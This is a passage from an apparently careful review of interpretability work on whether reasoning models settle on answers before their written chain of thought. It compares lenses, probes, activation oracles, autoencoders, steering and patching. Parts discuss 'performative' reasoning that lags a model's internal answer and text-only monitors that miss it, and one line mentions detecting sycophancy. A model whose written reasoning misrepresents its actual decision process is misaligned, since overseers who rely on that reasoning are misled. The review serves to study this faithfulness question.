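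This seems to have happened in at least one model. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output scores, which lowers the probabilities. All 5,880 of its mismatches were confabulated steps, yet none of its traces showed commitment two or more steps before the text reached the answer. Across all the models, about 85% of confabulated steps were in traces without such an early commitment. Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely. In those steps, the answer's probability averaged 0.85 and never fell below the threshold, so the description fits them well. It is less clear how many of the other confabulated steps it fits.

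The lens can also miss an answer that the model has evidently found. In one MATH-500 trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16, but the probability of the answer was still 0.00. It rose to 1.00 in the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may capture readiness to state the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

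### How far the checks support the measure

To check the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a separate run of the model, with a prompt designed to make the model describe what that state contains. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of readings from middle layers. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not.

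Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. This is plausible, but the figures would be the same if the lens almost never found the answer in the middle layers. Like a cue, Patchscopes can also trigger new computation, because the model processes the copied state through further layers before it replies. If the state held only 147 and the need to divide by 3, those layers might do the division. Some of the answers that only Patchscopes found could therefore have been computed after the state was copied.

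The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and problem set. But Li and colleagues trained the tuned lens on only 30 problems, and its matrix for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has nearly 13 million entries. With so little training, it may still be similar to the logit lens, which would make close agreement unsurprising. High agreement is also easy to reach if both lenses label most steps as uncommitted.

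They also tested whether the answer's direction in the residual stream affects the output by subtracting the state's component along it. The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers changed between right and wrong. They subtracted up to ten times the component and reported results for the strength that most changed the answer's probability. Subtracting more than the full component reverses it instead of removing it, and some of the resulting text consisted of repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction matters for writing the answer, but this doesn't show that the model had chosen the answer earlier.

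Li and colleagues also tested whether lens readings show where a forced answer is more likely to be correct. They took 2,088 traces in which confabulated steps were the only prominent type of mismatch. They cut each trace at the confabulated step where the correct answer's lens probability was highest, and forced an answer. The forced answer was correct 7.8 percentage points more often there than at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than one or two steps away. The advantage over nearby steps was about 8 points on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, but there was none on the harder problems in MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

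## Probes trained to find the answer before any cue

The logit lens can find an answer only if an intermediate layer represents it much as the last layer would. A probe doesn't have this limitation, because researchers train it to recognize the answer in whatever form the model's state contains it. It also reads the state at the prefix tokens, so it needs no cue. But because a probe is trained, a successful one may have found an answer that the model had already settled on, or it may have learned to work out the answer from other information in the state.

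### How linear and attention probes work

Suppose a question has four options, and h is the residual stream at one token after some layer. A linear probe has a weight vector w_a and a constant b_a for each option a, and predicts

p(a) = exp(w_a · h + b_a) / Σ_c exp(w_c · h + b_c),

where the sum runs over the four options. To train it, researchers collect many reasoning traces, record h at points along them, and label each point with the letter the model eventually gave. Training adjusts the weights to fit these labels and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

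An attention probe reads every token up to the cut and learns how much weight to give each one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes it with a query vector q, which sets the weights, and a value vector v. If each option has its own value vector, the score of option a after n tokens is

s_a = Σ_j α_j (v_a · h_j), where α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k).

Both sums run from 1 to n. The weights α_j add up to one, so each score is a weighted average of the tokens' contributions. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

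A probe is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it can use anything in the model's state that helps with that prediction. If a model tends to choose the longest option, for instance, a probe could learn to predict that option before the model has compared any of them. A tuned lens has a similar weakness, but it is trained on general text rather than only on predicting the final answer.

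### Probes compared with forced answers and a reader of the text

Boppana and colleagues compared attention probes with forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions. They trained one probe per layer on MMLU-Redux traces cut at random places, so that the probes would work at any point in a trace, and tested them on 528 other questions. They used the same probes on GPQA-Diamond without further training.

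Their third method was a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read only the text. It was told to predict which letter the reasoning model would choose, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text so far showed no clear leaning.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer often matched R1's final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. The best probe averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in each trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved together. To summarize this contrast, Boppana and colleagues measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the reasoning, then calculated the difference between the monitor's slope and those of the other two methods.

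| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and monitor | Slope gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A large gap means the text became more revealing while the probe improved little because it was already accurate. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, though they say they don't mean the model is being deceptive. A gap near zero means both improved at the same rate, which they take as a sign of genuine reasoning. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its gap on MMLU-Redux.

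The size of the gap also depends on how cautious the monitor is. The monitor was prompted to prefer "N/A" to guessing too early, and "N/A" never matches a final answer. It therefore shows when the text reveals a leaning, which can be much later than when a reader could guess the answer. On an easy question, another capable model could often predict R1's letter just by solving the question.

In one trace, R1 was asked what "New World Order" had meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's probability for option B was already over 90% at the end of the prompt and stayed there. In another trace, about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for B, which used Python 2 syntax. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to C. So a probe can give a high probability to an answer that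 the model later abandons, even though it is trained only to predict the final one.

### Backtracking, model size and early exit

If the model had settled on an answer, we would expect it to reconsider less often. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. The monitor marked a change of course, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realization, at 2.0% of steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

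Boppana and colleagues say in their abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which implies a much larger difference than twofold. Part of the difference also comes from how the traces were grouped, because a trace in which the model changed its answer and the probe's prediction shifted too would not count as high-confidence. The researchers found no consistent relationship between when the model reconsidered and when the probe's prediction shifted. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond, and the pattern changed with the length of the window.

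They also trained probes on four smaller models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs). The probes' average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. Small models may recall fewer answers immediately and have to work out more of them as they write. But some of the differences may come from the probes, because these results are for the best layer of each model, and most of the 14-billion model's probes failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

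Finally, Boppana and colleagues tested whether a model could stop reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, with the probe's prediction taken as the answer. With a confidence threshold of 95%, this saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, it saved 61% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 95% of the accuracy, and saved 26% on GPQA-Diamond and kept 98%. Since this rule never adds a cue, the results show that the information needed to answer was often in the activations well before the reasoning ended. They don't show whether the model had already combined that information.

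### Whether a pooling probe assembles the answer

Boppana and colleagues report that the linear probe's average accuracy was 31.9% at its best layer, only slightly above chance, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe. They conclude that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, which the attention probe learns to find, rather than keeping it at every token.

Another possible explanation is that the attention probe combines pieces of evidence that the model has not yet combined. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* notes that "pooling across the sequence recovers signal that no single position retains".

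Suppose the model has ruled out A at one token, B at another and D at a third, and that each token's state represents only its own conclusion. At the first token, the probe's contributions might be −9 for A and 0 for the other three options, which would leave those three tied at 33%. The other two tokens do the same for B and D. If the probe gives the three tokens equal weight, the average scores are −3 for A, B and D and 0 for C, and C gets a probability of

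1 / (1 + 3e⁻³) ≈ 0.87.

No token favoured C over both of its remaining rivals. The probe itself completed the argument by elimination.

An attention probe couldn't complete every kind of argument itself. Each token's contribution depends only on that token's state, and the probe does little more than average these contributions. Averaging can count votes or combine reasons for and against an option, but it generally can't carry out a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous step's result. When an attention probe succeeds, it may still have done some of the work of finding the answer, but that work was probably simple.

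The linear probe's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a single set of weights had to work at every position of a long trace, and the model may represent an answer differently when reading the question than when checking a calculation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe at fixed positions, before the model generated anything, to predict with very high confidence whether it would call a tool. That decision is simpler than choosing among four answers, but the result shows that a single state can hold a decision.

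Training settings may also matter. Boppana and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best for the attention probe, then used the same ones for the linear probe. In that search, an attention probe with a learning rate a hundred times smaller was right only 25.5% of the time. A separate search for the linear probe might have improved its result too, though we can't tell by how much.

### Testing what the probe contributes

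Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels to check that their attention probe wasn't learning the task by itself. The random-label probe was right 28% of the time, about chance, and they conclude that their real probe reads out information "rather than performing separate extra computation". But random labels contain no rule that could help with new questions, so any probe trained on them would score near chance, even one powerful enough to solve the questions. The result rules out some mistakes in the experiment, but it provides little evidence about whether the real probe assembles the answer.

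Researchers worried that a probe might learn a task itself well before reasoning models existed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identified parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They point out that if a state preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random and ELMo had not been trained on them, a probe could only succeed by memorizing which label went with each word.

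They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved the probe's accuracy at finding parts of speech but made it much better at memorizing.

This control works because the same words appear in training and testing, but it has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe. The probe scored 74% on a control task of this kind, although the paper's other tests suggested that it relied heavily on what the probed model had learned. The control also measures memorizing rather than combining evidence, so even a highly selective attention probe might have assembled its answers itself.

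Probes trained on chains of thought need controls for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will recover the answer. Whether patching works depends on where in the chain the state comes from, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they were detecting more than position.

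The most useful control for early answers may be a classifier that sees only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) includes one, and scores each classifier by how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The text-only classifier scored 0.63. Probes a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, so they revealed little about the model's decision that wasn't in the text. The score jumped to 0.98 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the model's state may just contain a copy of what it had written. Boppana and colleagues' monitor doesn't work as this control because its instructions discouraged guessing. A text-only classifier trained on the same prefixes and labels as their probe would show how much of the probe's 88% depends on the activations.

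### A candidate about to be written

Han and colleagues raise the strongest objection to reading a probe's prediction as a belief. Just before a model writes a name, its state has to contain the information it needs to write that name. A probe trained on answers may detect that information even if the model has not chosen the name as its answer.

The puzzle experiment used two probes of the same kind just before the model named a wrong candidate. One was trained to predict that name and the other to predict the final answer, and only the first did well. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role, so the puzzle's wording doesn't reveal the answer. The experiment also used only tokens from before the model first named the right candidate.

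As they define it, the emission gap is the difference between the two probes' advantages over guessing. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

The next name has the higher baseline of the two because it is always wrong, so a probe that only excluded the right candidate would do better than chance. The gap was 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. A related measurement tested how often the probe found the final answer near the place where the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe found it 18% of the time sixteen tokens before that place, 39% four tokens before, 86% one token before and 39% two tokens after.

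Several controls support this result. A probe trained on shuffled names was right only 14% of the time, and one at random tokens elsewhere in the same solutions was right 20% of the time. To test whether their probe could detect a final answer, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right candidate to each state. The probe then found the answer 98% of the time with the vector at full strength, 32% at a tenth and 25% at a thirtieth, compared with 22% when they added nothing. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very weak. The model could still have stored its answer in a different form, which this check would not detect.

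Han and colleagues also ran an exploratory test in which they replaced the model's state before one name with its state from before another. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, about as often as with no replacement. As expected, this shows that the state before a name strongly affects which name comes next. Han and colleagues don't take the 0.5% as evidence that the final answer is insensitive to that state, because they had not fixed in advance how small an effect would count as none. They also replaced the whole state, so the test doesn't isolate the signal their probe reads.

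Qwen3-8B showed the opposite result on MMLU in a setting closer to Boppana and colleagues', where an attention probe read the whole prefix. At positions where the next letter differed from the final one, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23. The final answer was readable with an advantage of 40 points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. Copying the most recent letter gave an advantage of only 17.5 points, so copying can't explain the result.

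On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it clearly wasn't solving the questions itself. But it could still have been combining considerations in the model's state to reach an answer, since mistaken considerations would lead it to the same wrong answer as the model.

Han and colleagues consider their puzzle results compatible with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found. A probe may be able to read the answer early on an easy multiple-choice question, where the model rarely writes its letter before the conclusion. In the puzzles, a probe just before a candidate's name mostly detects that name. Han and colleagues object to inferring that the model has decided just because a probe can read the answer. They tried to run the same protocol on both tasks to find out what reversed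 the result, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles. They note that this failure is not evidence that the information is absent.

The probe's reading of the "New World Order" trace is hard to explain by the next letter alone. R1 went through all four options three times, so a probe that followed upcoming mentions should have moved from option to option, but this one stayed with B. The 215 traces in which confidence never fell below 90% are also hard to explain this way. Han and colleagues' objection therefore applies less to these steady readings than to a brief rise in one candidate's probability. It remains unclear whether the model or the probe had combined the evidence for B.

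### Readers that describe activations in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give such a model a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation v to the state h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

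h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then processes these states through its remaining layers and writes a reply. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and predictions of nearby text. They tested it on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. They warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

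An oracle can do far more computation than an attention probe, so, like Patchscopes, it might finish a calculation that the model had only set up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle can also recover the nearby text from an activation and paraphrase it, or answer from its own knowledge. With an oracle, as with a cue, the question may therefore produce an answer that the model had not yet reached.

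An oracle's replies, like forced answers, depend on how the question is worded. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Jo then gave an oracle the activations from 16 of these recommendations, including the tokens where the model stated its choice, and varied only the question put to the oracle.

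| Question to the oracle | Times it replied "walk" |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

The activations were identical each time, so a researcher who tried only the first question might have concluded that they contained no answer. Closed questions can also mislead, because the oracle replies even when the activations contain no answer. Given activations from unrelated prompts, it still chose an option, and 83% of its clear choices were "drive".

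Jo used the closed question to read the model's activations just before it gave its recommendation. The oracle replied "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that reasoning sometimes overrode it late. But Jo's oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B. If it recovered the question about the car wash from the activations, it might have replied "walk" because that is how Qwen3-8B answers this question. Jo shows that the replies didn't just repeat nearby words, but the oracle could still have answered the question itself.

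A default reply can also hide useful information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that one oracle usually said "No" when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, and was right only half the time. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases well, scoring 0.83 on the same scale as in *Why2Speak*. They also found that oracles explained a model's backtracking better when given activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one, which is further evidence that the relevant information is often spread across tokens.

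Natural language autoencoders put a model's activations into words without asking the model a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one model describes an activation and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. After Claude Opus 4.6 finished the first line of a couplet, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the next line ended with the rhyme "rabbit". This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme several words in advance, without any cue.

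Descriptions that allow good reconstruction can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder whose training started from implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the others, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details.

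Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a case close to a forced answer. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately and used an autoencoder to describe its state at the last token before the answer. A judge checked whether each description mentioned a plausible technique for the problem. Such mentions increased early in the autoencoder's training and decreased later, even as reconstruction kept improving. However, a reader could also guess a plausible technique from the problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. An oracle or autoencoder therefore needs a text-only comparison at least as much as a probe does.

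### When a probe and a forced answer agree

Suppose R1's forced answer is B after the second paragraph of its reasoning, and an attention probe on the same prefix also predicts B. The probe's input doesn't include the cue, so the cue's wording can't have produced its prediction. The agreement makes it much less likely that B is a placeholder, especially if the probe is also accurate on new questions. A probe would also help to explain cases like the run of Ds in Mo and colleagues' problem about 3 inches and 2 feet. If it had favoured no answer there, that would have suggested that the D came from the cue.

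The probe and the forced answer can agree often even if they rely on unrelated information. If each matches the final answer on 90% of questions, they must agree on at least 80%. Boppana and colleagues found that both were wrong on about 40% of questions at the start of R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond. Agreement on an answer that the model later abandons would be more informative, because the probe's training would not lead it to predict such an answer unless something in the current state favours it.

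Agreement is weaker evidence about whether the model had a stored estimate or inferred the answer afresh, because the cue's tokens and the attention probe can both gather evidence from the whole prefix. That evidence may be widely spread. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested a model that answered questions after reading a written rationale. Removing every sentence that declared an answer changed its accuracy on LogiQA by only about half a percentage point, and removing progressively more of the ending suggested that useful information ran through the whole text. In the example with three rejected options, the probe and the cue would both produce C even if the model had never combined the three rejections.

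But the probe is much simpler than the model, which limits how much inference could have remained after the cue. If a weighted average of the prefix's states is enough to find B, the model had done nearly all the computation before the cue, and at most a simple combination of those states remained. For a multiple-choice question that depends on recall, having only that step left differs little from having a stored estimate. The difference would be large for 147 / 3, but nobody has shown that a probe of this kind can find the answer to an open-ended calculation before the model is about to write it.

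When a probe and a forced answer disagree, either could be the better measure of the model's current belief. In the distilled models, the probes became more accurate during the reasoning while the forced answers did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that abruptly ending the reasoning creates text unlike anything these models would write themselves, so the cue may have failed to elicit an answer the model already had. However, the probe learned to predict final answers. If a model has just begun to doubt A and usually ends up with C in such cases, the probe could predict C while the model still favours A. The forced answer would then better reflect the model's current preference.

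R1 itself showed the reverse pattern early in its reasoning on MMLU-Redux. When the two methods disagreed, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe's prediction did. The model may have used the cue's tokens to complete an inference too complex for the probe, or it may already have represented the answer in a form the probe couldn't detect.

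## Interventions that change the internal state

Suppose a probe finds 49 in a model's state before the cue, and the forced answer is also 49. The model may have read the stored 49, or it may have divided 147 by 3 again. In Merin's prompts about capitals, a decoder could find the country at a position where the model didn't use it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) also found that probes could read a model's confidence in its own answers at several positions where changing the state had no effect on the confidence it reported. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its state and see whether the answer changes.

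### Steering, patching and blocking

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw,

where h is the state at some layer, w is a direction and α sets the strength. To steer a model towards calling sentences plausible, a researcher might take its average state on sentences it calls plausible, subtract its average state on sentences it calls implausible, and add a multiple of the difference. If the model then accepts a sentence it would have rejected, the direction can influence its answer.

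Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. In the usual version, described in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the model answers correctly in one run and fails in a second after the researcher alters the input. If copying a state from the first run into the second restores the correct answer, that state carries information the answer depends on. A researcher can also patch between two unaltered problems, for example by replacing the state at the full stop after "147" with one from a problem where the sum is 156. If the model then answered 52 instead of 49, it must have used information at that position, though this could be the sum or the quotient.

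Attention blocking prevents one token from reading another without changing the stored states. The researcher sets the attention score for that pair of tokens to minus infinity, which gives the second token no weight. Suppose a researcher blocks the cue from reading "/ 3" in the question. The model should no longer answer 49 if it had yet to divide, but its answer should not change if it had already stored the quotient where the cue can still read it.

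### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models had reached before they began to reason, then tried to change those answers. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

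They built the probe by taking the difference between two averages of the state at the final colon, one over training questions the model went on to answer "yes" and one over those it answered "no". They scored it by how well it ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The accuracies in the next table are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the range across them.

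| Question | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answer changes when reasoning is removed | Answer changes after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% / 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 86% / 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 72% / 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
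| Does the conclusion follow? | 69% / 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers from each combination and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that pointed to the opposite answer.

They explain the probes' weaker performance on logical deduction by saying that models work out these answers while reasoning. But reasoning improved accuracy about as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. The two smallest Qwen models also kept their original answers to all 50 logical deduction questions when their reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis and "So the best answer is:", which forced them to answer from the question alone. Yet the AUC of their probes was only about 0.7. Either these models had stored their answers in a form the probe couldn't read, or they worked them out after the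 cue. The 50 questions may have been easier than average, since the models had answered all of them correctly, but the gap between the unchanged answers and the probe results is still large.

To steer a model, Cox and colleagues added the difference vector at every token it wrote, at the layer where the probe worked best. On questions the model had got right, they steered it towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength until they could no longer extract an answer from its replies. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work, they report that this flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. In the workshop paper, they say only that it "often flips" answers.

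A flip rate of 50% isn't impressive by itself, because a model that has lost track of a yes-or-no question and is guessing will also change its answer half the time. For comparison, Cox and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. As the strength increased, the flip rate for random vectors generally approached about 50%, but steering along the probe's direction always flipped more answers. The difference was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which the random vectors disturbed less.

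When steering led to a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the written reasoning. They highlight two faults, confabulation and non-entailment. In confabulation, the reasoning includes a false premise that supports the new answer, as when a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

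Responses with both faults, false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, seem to have been more common than responses with only one. Cox and colleagues classified 200 responses a second time to check the judge's consistency. In the first round, 108 of these had both faults, 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment. Cox and colleagues cite the confabulations' coherence as evidence that steering changes the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. This is persuasive for those cases, but in many others the reasoning had largely broken down.

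### Whether steering reveals an answer or supplies one

Cox and colleagues conclude that their direction is meaningful, affects the answer and is available before the reasoning starts, but they leave open whether steering edits an early commitment. There is good reason for this caution, because they added the vector only at tokens after the prompt, so the state at the colon, where the probe had read the answer, never changed. If the model had stored "no" there, later tokens could still attend to it while the steering pushed them towards "yes". Steering might also flip the answer of a model that had stored nothing.

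The vector was also present while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase. They argue that the vector does more than favour a word, because it also changes the facts the model writes. When they passed the direction for anachronisms through the output matrix, "impossible" was among the top five tokens for three of the five models. Adding a general concept like impossibility at every token could lead the model to write facts that fit the concept and then base its answer on that text. In that case, the steering would have imposed a judgement without changing one the model had already stored.

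Removing a direction from the model's internal state tests for a stored answer better than adding one, because removal has nothing to erase if the model stored nothing there. When Li and colleagues tried this, an average of 12–17% of answers, depending on the model, switched between right and wrong, though some of their settings reversed the direction rather than removing it. Another useful test would be to change only the state at the colon and see whether this affects the answer after a stretch of untouched reasoning.

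The results with misleading reasoning suggest that the effect might not last. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the coming answer almost perfectly, yet reasoning edited to point the other way changed that answer more than half the time in every model. The models may well have had an answer at the colon before the edited reasoning changed it.

Steering was much less effective in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUC for anachronisms was still above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depend more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering reasoning models along the direction for the decision to call a tool. This changed what the models did in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model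 and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. Because that range is so wide, a high probe score is a poor guide to how much steering along a direction will change a model's behavior.

### Trying to change a carry

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton tried to change an intermediate result, the carry in an addition. Adding 1218 and 2317 requires carrying 1 from the units column to the tens, which gives 3535. If the model carried 0 and did everything else the same, it would answer 3525. The test is demanding because a successful intervention must change one digit by a known amount and leave the others alone, which a general disturbance is unlikely to do.

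Dalton used two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one saved after supervised fine-tuning and the other after all its training, including reinforcement learning. At the last token of the prompt, linear probes correctly identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the earlier version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes' accuracy was 57% and 61%, so they could barely detect the carry there.

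The first intervention set the state's component along the probe's direction to its average value for the opposite carry. Compared with equally large changes in random directions, this had effectively no effect on the log-odds between the predicted answer and the original one (a shift of 0.004 in the earlier version and −0.002 in the final one).

The second, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the state to exchange between two problems. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems with opposite carries and tested it on 64 new pairs. The exchange produced the complete predicted answer in one pair (1.6%) for the earlier version and eight pairs (12.5%) for the final one. These rates are low for an exchange that covered about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

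The third was activation patching. At layer 27 of 32, Dalton replaced the states at the eight tokens just before the relevant column's calculation. This never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 pairs. An exploratory test on the model's own reasoning was slightly more encouraging. Patches at two late layers raised the odds of the predicted digit by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, but the test included only 15 pairs.

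### Forced answers in the same model

Dalton also forced answers throughout the reasoning, in an appendix with a subsection titled "Decodability Is Not Commitment". The reasoning came from 77 problems with four- or six-digit numbers, each solved by three versions of the model. Many of the answers forced before any reasoning were right. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the reasoning, and recovered near the end.

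The next table shows how many answers were already committed at a given cut, meaning correct at that cut and every later one. It gives the range across combinations of which version wrote the reasoning, which version answered, and how long the numbers were.

| Point in the reasoning | Answers already committed |
|---|---|
| Halfway | 0–19% |
| 80% | 0–44% |
| End | 40–84% |

A stable wrong answer never counts as committed, so these figures underestimate how often the forced answers had stopped changing. The late rise is still clear, since most answers that became stably correct did so in the second half.

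Dalton warns that the early fall may not mean the model deleted a known answer, because a prefix that ends in the middle of a column may draw the reply towards a partial result even if the state still contains enough information for the full sum. If the model had stored the correct sum when it read the question, the cue often failed to retrieve it later. The unfinished working apparently interfered if the model was instead calculating the sum at each cue.

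### When the intervention may be at fault

Dalton's interventions failed, roughly as we would expect under fresh inference. Both numbers stayed in the prompt, so changing an earlier copy of the carry would not affect a model that computes the carry when it needs it. But the interventions may also have missed the carry. As Dalton notes, the model could spread it over more tokens and layers, or represent it in a form that a single direction or an exchange of dimensions can't isolate. The patch at layer 27 might also have come after the model had used the carry.

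A researcher can help separate these possibilities with a positive control, which applies the same intervention where the model certainly uses the value, before relying on a failure. Merin replaced the directions that encode an intermediate value one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it, and the model wrote the replacement in 61% of pairs, compared with none for random directions. A similar replacement at an already written value, which the model would read four tokens later, changed the result in 81% of pairs. Merin argues that a failure is informative only when compared with a success at a similar distance and signal strength. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but it didn't pass their validity check, so they don't count its failure as evidence against Cox and colleagues.

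Patching can redirect a computation when the model depends on the patched value. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested a model that runs its layers repeatedly on chains of ten facts. The patch replaced the part of the state that represented an intermediate entity with the corresponding part from a chain with a different start but the same remaining steps. After the fifth loop, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 77–98% of cases.

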